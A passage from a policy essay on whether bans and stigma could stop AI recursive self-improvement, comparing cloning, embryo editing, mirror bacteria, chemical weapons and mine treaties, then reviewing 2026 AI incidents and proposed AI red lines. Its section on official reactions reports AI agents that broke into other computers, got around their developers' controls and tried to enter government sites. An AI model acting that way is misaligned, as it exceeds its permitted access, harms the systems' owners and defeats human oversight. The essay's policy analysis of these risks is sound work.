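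Dasdan argues that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma of this kind. He cites the drone war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both armies went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. This is weak evidence about a ban, because the two countries were at war and had never agreed to limit drones. His argument about repeated dealings is better. Rivals who expect to meet again can keep a bargain by threatening to retaliate if someone breaks it, but they need to see what the others are doing. Dasdan says they must see it perfectly, but game theorists have shown that rough signals can be enough. Without inspectors, AI developers may lack even those. And if they believe that the first company to achieve recursive self-improvement will win for good, they will expect no later chance to punish it.

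Developers talk as if they face one of these two problems, though it is hard to tell which. Dario Amodei has said that an extra year or two spent on safety could greatly reduce the danger (Moran 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as committing it only to admitting outside evaluators and leaving any slowdown to the industry as a whole. He also takes the prospectus to mean that recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

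On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary", and not to bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He may well mean it, but competition has already led some developers to loosen their own safety policies, and shareholders who bought in expecting growth will object if a rival pulls ahead.

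### Bans that met demand

Biology has several prohibitions on things that somebody might pay for, and they have not fared equally well.

The taboo against reproductive cloning is the most successful example. After Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, many governments made it illegal to create a cloned baby. But the UN General Assembly passed only a non-binding declaration in 2005, after governments had disagreed about cloning embryos for research, and the United States has no federal statute that specifically forbids cloning a person. In 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement, claimed that it had produced the first cloned child. It never provided evidence, and no credible claim has followed.

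Cloning became a small business. Companies clone pet dogs, horses and farm animals, usually charging around $50,000 for a dog. This trade has not weakened the ban on cloning people, probably because nobody can confuse cloning an animal with cloning a person. Demand for cloned children was also low, since infertile couples could already use in vitro fertilisation or donated eggs and sperm. The method was alarming too, because Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts and few parents would accept those odds.

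Human germline editing, which changes an embryo's genes in a way that its descendants inherit, has a larger potential market. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He seems to have expected acclaim, but scientists condemned the experiment almost unanimously. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. China later made it a specific crime to implant an edited embryo.

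The punishment was quick and personal, as the model suggests it must be for a valuable capability. But several American scientists had known of the plan beforehand, and none made it public. The prohibition was also widespread. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo and none explicitly permitted it.

Investors arrived a few years later. In 2025 Preventive, a San Francisco company, announced that it had raised about $30 million for research on editing embryos. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that its backers included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and that the company had looked at places with looser laws, such as the United Arab Emirates. Another American start-up, Manhattan Genomics, started that year with similar aims. Both companies said they wanted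 to prevent inherited disease and promised to establish safety before any pregnancy.

In May 2025, three professional and industry bodies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing. Since 2015, the US Congress has also attached a clause to the budget that prevents the drug regulator from considering applications to try it. No company had announced a pregnancy by the end of 2025, so the ban on the practice itself was still holding.

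Even so, the stigma was weakening. He Jiankui worked in secret until his announcement, while the new founders argued for embryo editing openly and raised money for it. By the 1980s no government would defend poison gas so openly. Embryo screening makes the commercial motive clearer, because it already lets most couples who carry an inherited disease have healthy children. Much of the remaining demand would come from parents who want to improve a healthy child, a far larger group of customers.

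The campaign against mirror bacteria began before anyone had a product to defend. Most molecules of life come in one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms, and the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of this in the journal *Science*, arguing that nobody should create such an organism without strong evidence that it would be safe, and that funders should not pay for attempts. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. Some of them had been working towards one, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up her project.

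Researchers met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss where to draw the line on mirror-life research, and by the end of that year a UNESCO bioethics committee had recommended a precautionary global moratorium. No treaty followed, and the scientists' restraint has not really been tested, because nobody can yet make a mirror bacterium.

The 38 scientists reduced the commercial cost of their proposal by not restricting mirror-image molecules, which drug developers want because the body breaks them down slowly. But a mirror version of the ribosome, the machinery cells use to make proteins, could produce such drugs cheaply and would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. Any rule on recursive self-improvement would similarly have to deal with useful intermediate steps, and AI companies already sell the products of the early ones.

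Demand for a banned activity, and how easily it can be told apart from legal work, seem to explain more of these outcomes than the strength of the law does. Reproductive cloning had few prospective customers and was easy to tell apart from the legal trade. Embryo editing has more, and clinics already have most of the skills and equipment it needs. Mirror bacteria have no buyers yet, so the scientists who proposed the ban did not have to overcome opposition from an industry.

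### How stigma can reach a company

Commerce also exposes a company to pressures that a weapons institute does not face. Biopreparat's weapons had one customer, the Soviet military, which wanted them. Five customers accounted for about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and nearly half of its revenue passed through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If those three companies decided that Anthropic had done something disgraceful, they could quickly do it more harm than Western governments did to Biopreparat over a decade.

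Political and market pressure can lead a company to give up a weapon that its government has not banned. The United States never joined the treaty banning cluster bombs, but in 2016 Textron, their last American manufacturer, announced that it would stop making them, citing falling orders and a political environment that made foreign sales hard to approve. Textron gave up little, because cluster bombs were a small part of a business that also made aircraft and helicopters. An AI developer would have much more reason to resist a ban on a capability that was part of its main product.

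The companies best placed to punish Anthropic for breaking a taboo also have money at stake in it. According to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), Google and Microsoft bought shares in a private sale alongside the public offering, and Amazon and Google are among the partners Anthropic has promised to pay for computing. A supplier that cut Anthropic off would lose those payments. It might accept that loss after a catastrophe, but probably not over a violation that had hurt nobody.

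Investors have not shown much revulsion so far. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), and the shares still sold above the expected price range. These investors were buying into a lawful business, so their enthusiasm does not prove that they would tolerate a broken ban. But if they did object, they could do little more than sell their shares, because the founders keep control through a special class of share. That control would also help the founders resist shareholders who wanted them to break a ban.

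Insurers can sometimes restrain a company by refusing to cover it, but they have less influence over a company that already has to operate without full cover. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that Anthropic told investors even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic could also afford to operate without full cover, since it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, before its public offering. A small company that needs insurance to win its first contracts would be easier to stop.

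Commercial pressure does not always favour restraint. In the same filing, Anthropic warned that its dispute with the Pentagon over limits on Claude's use might lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Customers who dislike risk may avoid a company that has quarrelled with its government as readily as one that has broken a rule. If the government itself wanted the forbidden capability, a company could lose business by keeping the ban.

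## What happens to a norm after it is broken

Stigma can hurt a government or company only while others treat the forbidden act as a disgrace, and a breach tests whether they still do. As a rule of thumb, a norm survives if others call the breach a violation, the violator denies it and some penalty follows. The norm decays if others ignore the breach or the violator openly defends it. Cases since the 1980s broadly support this rule, but they also show that a norm can survive while the violator keeps breaking it.

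### Disputing a case and disputing the rule

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) argue in *Things we lost in the fire* that the effect of a public challenge to a norm depends on what the challenger disputes. Researchers used to treat any such challenge as damage. In a dispute over application, the parties accept the norm but disagree about whether it covers a particular case or what it requires there. A dispute over validity is about whether the norm should bind anyone at all. A government accused of firing tear gas disputes application if it says the shells held only smoke, and validity if it says armies should be free to use gas.

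In later work they call a norm robust when the people it addresses accept it and mostly follow it. A violation alone does little harm as long as others still call it a violation. A norm may be weakening when people move from arguing about particular cases to arguing about the rule itself, or when the arguments never settle, because people then lose track of what would count as a breach.

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's example of a healthy dispute is the "responsibility to protect", a principle that UN members adopted in 2005. It obliges states to protect their people from genocide and similar crimes, and other states to step in if they fail. When a cyclone hit Myanmar in 2008 and its rulers refused foreign help, the French foreign minister wanted to apply the principle there. Other governments disagreed, which made it clearer that the principle does not cover natural disasters. Deitelhoff and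 Zimmermann count this as a gain, but their optimism now looks misplaced. The Security Council has not authorised force against a government on these grounds since 2011, although governments still endorse the principle in speeches.

By contrast, the ban on commercial whaling weakened. The International Whaling Commission adopted it in 1982, and American threats of sanctions helped end all commercial whaling by the end of the decade. The ban exempted scientific research, and Japan kept killing whales under that exemption, much as governments have justified weapons work by calling it defensive. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic hunt did not qualify as research. By then the whaling states were also disputing the ban, arguing that hunting plentiful species was legitimate. Norway had resumed commercial whaling in 1993, and Japan left the commission in 2019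 to do the same.

In *International Norm Disputes* (2023), Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues extended the comparison to six norms and reached a similar conclusion. In the modern cases, challengers moved on to attacking the norm itself when they thought the institutions behind it were unfair. In the two historical cases, privateering and the slave trade, the challengers' power mattered more.

Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, object to the idea of norm death, partly because it treats compliance as the best measure of a norm's health. They have a point, since people can still feel obliged to deny breaking a rule that is widely broken. But a ban on a dangerous capability is meant to stop anyone from building it, so the rule's survival is little comfort if people build it anyway.

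### Iraq's gas attacks

Iraq used gas against Iran for about five years and faced almost no penalty. A UN team confirmed the use of mustard gas and a nerve agent in March 1984. The Security Council issued a statement condemning chemical warfare but did not name Iraq until 1986. The United States condemned the attacks in March 1984, then restored full diplomatic relations with Iraq that November because it did not want Iran to win the war. Price says that the Reagan administration largely played down the attacks.

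With little international objection, Iraq's attacks grew larger, and Iran began making chemical weapons of its own. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing several thousand civilians by most estimates. The US Senate voted for sanctions that autumn, but the White House opposed them and they never became law.

By the rule of thumb, the norm should have decayed, but governments met in Paris in January 1989 to reaffirm the Geneva Protocol, and four years later they signed a treaty that also banned possession. Price, in an October 2013 guest post for the politics blog Duck of Minerva, reads the treaty as a response to Iraq's attacks. That is partly right, but the negotiations began before the worst attacks, and the end of the Cold War made agreement much easier. Iraq also never fully challenged the norm, because it denied the attacks for most of the war. The damage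 from the muted reaction came during the war, when it led Iraq's commanders to believe that gas was safe to use.

### Syria

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. The American government put the dead at 1,429, though other counts were much lower. President Obama, who had called chemical weapons a red line a year before, threatened air strikes. The British parliament voted against joining him, and he was struggling to win a vote in Congress when Russia proposed that Syria hand over its weapons instead. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention that autumn and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, the last of which left the country in June 2014.

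Price argued in his post that the attack had strengthened the taboo. Both sides in the war denied using gas, which implied that no one who wanted to be seen as a legitimate government could admit to it. The outcry was far louder than in the 1980s, and no other state rushed to copy Syria. The 1,400 deaths from gas nearly provoked outside intervention, which about 100,000 earlier deaths from other weapons had not.

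That contrast troubled some of Price's readers. The political scientist Charli Carpenter asked whether governments were defending the wrong norm, since bullets and bombs were killing far more civilians, and worried that the outcry over gas might make other atrocities look permissible. Price replied that this would matter only if governments would otherwise have done more about the other killings, and that he saw no evidence of it. His reply is convincing on that point, since nobody was planning to intervene in Syria before the gas attacks.

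Later events weakened his argument more than these critics did. Reports of chlorine attacks began in 2014, while Syria was still shipping out its declared stock. In 2019 Tobias Schneider and Theresa Lütkefend of the Global Public Policy Institute counted 336 chemical attacks in the war. They attributed about 98 percent to the government and found that roughly nine in ten came after Ghouta. A sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 killed more than 80 people, although Syria had claimed to have no sarin left.

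Governments did name and punish these violations. The United States struck a Syrian air base after Khan Shaykhun, and struck Syria again with Britain and France after an attack on Douma in 2018. That year the members of the convention gave the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) the power to identify who was responsible for attacks in Syria, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Russia had used its Security Council veto to end an earlier UN investigation. Reported attacks became rare after Douma, but by then the Syrian government had retaken most of the rebel areas near the capital and had less use for gas.

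The taboo survived but did not stop the attacks, though it probably affected how the government carried them out. Chlorine is less deadly than sarin, but it has many lawful uses and disperses quickly, which made the attacks easier to deny.

Syria began to cooperate only after rebels overthrew the Assad government in December 2024. The new government could admit that Syria still had chemical weapons because the disgrace belonged to the old one. Inspectors verified the destruction of 42 chemical munitions in August 2026, more than a decade after Assad's government claimed to have given up all its chemical weapons. Members have since restored Syria's rights, which Britain welcomed in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

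### Tear gas in Ukraine

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets police use tear gas but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. Ukraine accuses Russia of dropping it on trenches and buildings to force soldiers into the open, where they are easier to shoot. By Ukraine's count, this has happened more than 14,000 times since 2022, and troops needed medical care in about 3,000 cases (Quell, 2026, *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops*).

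The OPCW had confirmed that CS, a common tear gas, was present at several places in Ukraine, but it does not normally investigate who used a chemical. On 17 November 2026 Ukraine sent the convention's members a national report that tried to identify who used CS in one attack, near the village of Illinka on 20 September 2024. Two OPCW-approved laboratories had found CS in samples from the scene. The investigators also used a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel, which they say shows a drone dropping the grenade used in the attack. They traced grenades of that type to a Russian state factory and from there to a military arsenal, according to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*.

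Ukraine, a party to the war, ran the investigation itself. The OPCW confirmed that Ukraine's procedures met its standards, which makes the chemical evidence strong, but the case that Russian soldiers dropped the grenade depends on Ukraine's work.

Russia's envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, called the accusations a baseless "smear campaign" and said Ukraine was the one using banned chemicals, according to TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*. He also claimed the report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel, as Vivdych (2026) reported in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*. Russia disputes the facts but has not argued that armies should be free to use tear gas, so the norm is holding by Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's first test.

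Their other test is whether states still mostly comply, and by that test the norm looks weaker. If Ukraine's count is even roughly right, one army has made a forbidden weapon routine. Gas shocks people partly because it is rare, and a war with thousands of attacks could make it less shocking. Britain claimed in November, in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, that the norm was under greater pressure than at any time since states signed the convention. Britain is one of Russia's main accusers, partly because Russian agents used a nerve agent there in 2018, but the number of attacks supports its worry.

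The penalties have been real but small. On 24 November Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, with 46 votes against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to UA.News' *Russia lost the election to the OPCW's governing body*. The next day 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop and asked for the OPCW to identify those responsible, according to The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia*. More than four in five of the convention's 193 members did not join the call.

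Russia was already under heavy sanctions for the invasion, and losing a committee seat added little to them. In the earlier model of cheating, S is the penalty that exposure adds. S may be very small for a government that others already treat as an outlaw, however strongly they feel about the weapon.

### Leaving the mine and cluster munition treaties

Syria and Russia stayed in a treaty and denied breaking it. Several of Russia's neighbours have instead openly left the 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. Campaigners won that treaty by publicising the injuries mines had caused to civilians, and more than 160 states joined. It has no standing inspectorate, so it relies heavily on stigma.

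In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and Finland followed in April. The five countries argued that Russia, which never joined, had mined Ukraine on a vast scale, and that they might need mines to slow an invasion. Finland had destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012, but its parliament voted 157 to 18 to leave. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February.

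In March 2025, Lithuania became the first state to leave the 2008 convention on cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area. The United States, which is not a member, had already weakened the norm in 2023 when it began supplying cluster munitions to Ukraine. Several allies that belonged to the treaty voiced unease, but none punished the United States.

The Ottawa Convention lets a state withdraw on six months' notice, unless it is at war when the notice runs out. Ukraine was at war, so in July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the treaty, which the text does not provide for.

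None of the five departing governments claimed that mines were harmless, and they promised to keep protecting civilians. They argued that the treaty should no longer bind them, rather than that it permitted their plans, which is a narrow dispute about validity. Other members expressed regret and imposed no sanctions. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, warned that weakening the commitment would reduce the stigma and make it easier for warring parties elsewhere to use mines again.

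These were stable democracies with good records on humanitarian law, and several had supported the ban for decades. They changed their minds when the weapon looked useful against a threatening neighbor. This fits well with Devereaux's claim that states ban weapons once they have stopped being useful, though it also shows that a weapon can become useful again. No state has left the chemical or biological weapons conventions, perhaps because no threatened government has thought it needed those weapons.

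Openly withdrawing from a treaty is less dangerous than running a secret programme, because neighbours have warning. Under a landmine ban, six months' notice gives them some time to respond to a new minefield. The same notice would give much less protection under an AI ban, since a developer could train a stronger model in that time and might have lawfully done most of the preparation before the notice was given.

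### Official reactions to the 2026 AI incidents

The 2026 break-ins by AI agents did not violate any ban, so the official response shows only what developers have faced so far when their systems cause trouble.

The fullest response came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, which began an inquiry in the summer. The inquiry became public on 30 September, a day after technology leaders signed a voluntary accord on self-regulation at the White House (Ruberry 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). In mid-October the agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Each subpoena was more than 50 pages long and covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*). On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from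 Anthropic's executives (Curi 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). That is the latest publicly reported step, and no charge or fine is known to have followed.

The testimony demand arrived on the day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors, and the company raised a record sum less than four weeks later.

The FTC can sue over unfair or deceptive practices. That power suits cases where a company misled its customers, but it fits poorly when a company built something dangerous, told its customers the truth and harmed none of them. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, suggested in September that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in security tests end up hacking someone. Such a rule would penalize carelessness without stigmatizing the capability. Ferguson also belongs to a White House task force that seems more concerned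 with American leadership in AI than with regulating it, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face break-in, Axios reported. It is not known to have led to any penalty. The Democrats take control of the Senate in January and will then have subpoena power in both houses. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks what they plan to investigate. Its latest entries, up to 1 December, concern surveillance contractors, the export of Nvidia's chips and Google's dealings with schools, not runaway agents. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, but their case is about the safety and mental health of young ChatGPT users.

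Public opinion would support a harsher response. In an Associated Press-NORC poll, 64 percent of American adults said that AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. President Trump has nonetheless resisted calls to slow AI development, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

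The developers changed some of their behaviour. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, and restarted its largest planned run on 28 August. It stopped work more widely in September after another agent got around its controls. Embarrassment may have contributed to these changes, but so may fear of lawsuits or alarm at what the systems had done. The incidents continued, and Engadget reported that Anthropic's models were caught trying to get into government sites in October.

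*Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November the leaders of both companies renewed their calls for stricter rules and pointed to their own pauses. Using the pauses as a credential may be healthy, since a company that takes public credit for stopping will be more embarrassed if it is caught continuing. But no developer is known to have permanently given up a capability because of the incidents.

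The developers at least treated the break-ins as failures. Both companies disclosed them, and neither argued that its agents had been entitled to enter other people's computers. Developers do not treat recursive self-improvement as a failure. Anthropic published its estimate of how much of its own AI research Claude leads, and had no reason to hide it. A norm against recursive self-improvement would first have to make companies embarrassed to report such figures.

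If governments did ban it, the first disputes would probably be about which cases the ban covered. A company could say that its engineers had approved each step, or that its system had improved only the training tools, not the model itself. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann expect precise prohibitions to provoke fewer such disputes, but this one would be hard to define precisely. New methods would keep raising new cases, so the disputes might never end.

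An AI ban could also be called unfair, a charge that damaged some of the norms Zimmermann and colleagues studied. The countries with the best models would have the most influence over where to draw the line. A government that was behind could say, perhaps correctly, that the leaders had drawn it just above what their own models could do.

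## The AI red lines that have been proposed

Since 2024, scientists and campaigners have written several texts that state which dangerous AI capabilities a ban would forbid. Governments have signed statements about the same dangers, but none forbids creating a particular capability.

### What scientists and campaigners want to forbid

In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing and signed a *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI, and Andrew Yao, one of China's leading computer scientists. They agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss. No system should seek undue power or substantially help anyone design weapons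 of mass destruction. The last red line rules out systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they might cross the other lines, a risk the Biological Weapons Convention did not have to address because germs cannot deceive inspectors.

The signatories wanted governments to register the most advanced models and training runs. Countries would have access to global markets only if their domestic rules passed an international audit. But the researchers signed as individuals, and the statement did not bind any government.

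The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* took the idea to the United Nations in September 2025. Its organisers, including the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and the non-profit The Future Society, asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 200 people and 70 organisations backed it at the start, according to InfoCom, a Greek technology magazine. By July 2026 the organisers counted more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations. Signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ahmet Üzümcü, former head of the body that inspects chemical weapons sites. Z.ai, a Chinese AI developer, signed as a company.

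The organisers offer examples and leave the final list to scientists and diplomats. Some examples limit what people may do with AI:

- giving it control over nuclear launches;
- using it in weapons that kill without meaningful human control;
- mass surveillance and social scoring;
- letting it pose as a human;
- sexual exploitation of children;
- manipulating whole populations.

The other red lines concern what the systems themselves can do: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with weapons of mass destruction, self-replication or significant self-improvement without human authorisation, and systems that nobody can shut down once they are out of control. To enforce the red lines, the organisers want a treaty, national regulators that license and audit developers, and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

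The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and the public strongly supports developing it. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. More than 100,000 people signed within weeks, but the heads of the leading AI companies were not among them.

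The statement has no enforcement plan. Its bluntness might help a stigma form, as Hughes's absolute ban on gas did in 1922. But gas was easy to identify, whereas developers could argue for years about whether a system had reached superintelligence. The prohibition is also a moratorium, since it sets conditions for being lifted, and people may find it hard to feel revulsion at something they expect to permit later.

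On 24 September 2026, the institute went further on self-improvement in a statement that carries only the name of its president, Anthony Aguirre. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) asked every country to halt the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement". He also called for licences for developers, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and the exclusion of unsafe companies from national markets.

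The difference between Aguirre's halt and the earlier proposals matters for companies already automating their research. The Beijing statement and the *Global Call* both permit self-improvement that humans have approved. Neither forbids the research that Anthropic estimates Claude leads, because humans supervised it. Aguirre's halt might, depending on how a government defined recursive self-improvement, a term he left undefined.

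### What governments have signed

Governments came close to drawing red lines in May 2024, when they agreed at a summit in Seoul to identify the AI capabilities that could pose severe risks. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A draft of the Paris statement, which Transformer's *Leaked* published beforehand, did not mention thresholds for these capabilities, and the final version did not set any. China signed the statement, but the United States and Britain refused.

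Norway and Finland led the next attempt after the AI break-ins of summer 2026. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), dated 21 September, notes that AI systems have recently got around safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Its signatories want companies to submit to mandatory testing and independent evaluation. They also want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed. Crossing a threshold would not break any rule, however, and the signatories did not say where any threshold lies.

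Reports differ on how many countries signed. The Finnish president's office listed 22 names on the day, which Aguirre's institute reported as 22 countries. But two of the names were Finland's president and prime minister, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. That leaves 20 states, the figure that Karadeglija (2026), in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, also gives. By 20 November the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, counted 32 states and the Commission, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. The original list did not include the United States, China, Britain, Japan, India or France, which was preparing its own text.

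Emmanuel Macron presented the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) in Paris on 9 November. Its signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), evaluators would look especially at cyberattacks, at chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and at loss of control. The parties would publish non-sensitive results in a shared public repository. Developers promise to disclose known risks, admit qualified outside evaluators and build ways to shut their systems down. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks without reprisal.

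Some of these duties are easier to check than a prohibition would be. Anyone can see whether a company has published an evaluation, for example. But a company could publish every evaluation on time, admit that its model has a dangerous capability, and still be keeping its promises. The whistleblower channels could help expose a hidden project, but most of the leading laboratories are in the United States, which has not signed.

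The Paris signatory totals differ too. Six states (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies signed at the launch. Four civil society groups also signed, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), which drew on the Canadian prime minister's office. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* names Japan as an early endorser, but Japan is not among those six states. Its prime minister had taken part in the meeting, which may explain the confusion. Gill counted 17 states and 10 developers by 20 November. Three days later Macron claimed 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, dpa-AFX reported. Macron was counting people, and one country can supply two leaders, as Finland did, so his total does not necessarily mean another state had joined.

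The ten companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Google and Meta stayed out. Three large American companies therefore accepted commitments that their own government had declined. Weapons treaties have not worked this way, because companies cannot join them. Customers and journalists can hold a company to its promise even when its government has made none.

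Barbados and the United Nations hosted the last of these meetings, in Bridgetown on 23 November. Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Gill had already said that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. In their closing text, the Bridgetown Call to Action, the hosts mostly urge governments, companies and foundations to invest in poorer countries' ability to develop AI and cope with its risks. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* describes the text as a political appeal and reports that nobody knows yet which countries will formally support it.

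The most concrete idea at Bridgetown came from the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, who wants her government to buy AI systems only if it gets an emergency switch for them. A small country could insist on that without waiting for the US government, if enough other buyers did the same. The switch would limit what happens to a system after sale, but it would not affect systems that developers keep for themselves.

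### The United States and China

Neither the United States nor China signed the Call for Control or the Paris Call when the texts opened for signature, and neither is known to have joined since. This badly weakens both texts, because nearly all the developers that could build the capabilities in question are in those two countries.

The American government has openly rejected the idea. On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States opposed any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI. A week later he signed a voluntary accord with six American technology companies instead. His officials still attend the meetings. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris talks, and the government planned to send a senior diplomat to Bridgetown.

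China has been less hostile in public. The *Global Call* campaign lists China's premier, Li Qiang, among leaders who have supported binding international limits. Several Chinese scientists and institutes have also signed the campaign's text, but their signatures do not commit the government to anything.

The United States and China have agreed on one red line. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Like Nixon when he renounced germ weapons, they probably gave up little, since neither government is known to have wanted to hand over the decision. The promise also covers how AI is used rather than what it is capable of, and neither country has agreed to let the other check compliance.

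The United States and China have begun to widen their talks on AI. After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. Neither side is known to have offered to give up a capability.

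An incident channel resembles the duty to consult in Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention. It could keep governments from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack. It would be little use against a covert programme, since a government hiding one will not report it. Article V was available the whole time the Soviet Union was denying that Biopreparat made weapons.

### Which lines a stranger could see being crossed

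The *Global Call* sorts its examples into uses and behaviours. A norm depends more on whether a rule forbids building something or only doing something with it, and the two divisions do not match. The campaign's line on cyberattacks forbids the "uncontrolled release" of dangerous agents, and its line on weapons of mass destruction forbids "deployment". A company could therefore train a model able to help make a biological weapon and keep it on its own computers without crossing either line. Only the lines on self-replication, self-improvement and shutdown extend to development.

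The table sorts the main red lines from the scientists' and campaigners' texts by that test. A "stranger" is someone outside the developer or government concerned who has no special access.

| Line | Forbids | Could a stranger tell? |
|---|---|---|
| AI deciding on a nuclear launch | Use | No, command systems are secret |
| Weapons that kill without meaningful human control | Use | Partly: the death is visible, the degree of control is not |
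| Mass surveillance and social scoring | Use | Partly: large systems are hard to hide, but AI's role in them is not |
| AI posing as a human | Use | Often, because anyone can test a public service |
| Making sexual images of children | Use | Yes, once the images circulate |
| Releasing agents that can attack infrastructure | Use | After an attack, if someone traces it |
| Deploying models that help make weapons of mass destruction | Use | Partly: outside specialists can test a public model |
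| Building systems able to copy themselves without approval | Development | No, unless a copy escapes |
| Building systems able to improve themselves without approval | Development | No |
| Building systems that nobody can shut down | Development | No, until a shutdown fails |
| Building superintelligence | Development | No, and specialists would dispute the definition |

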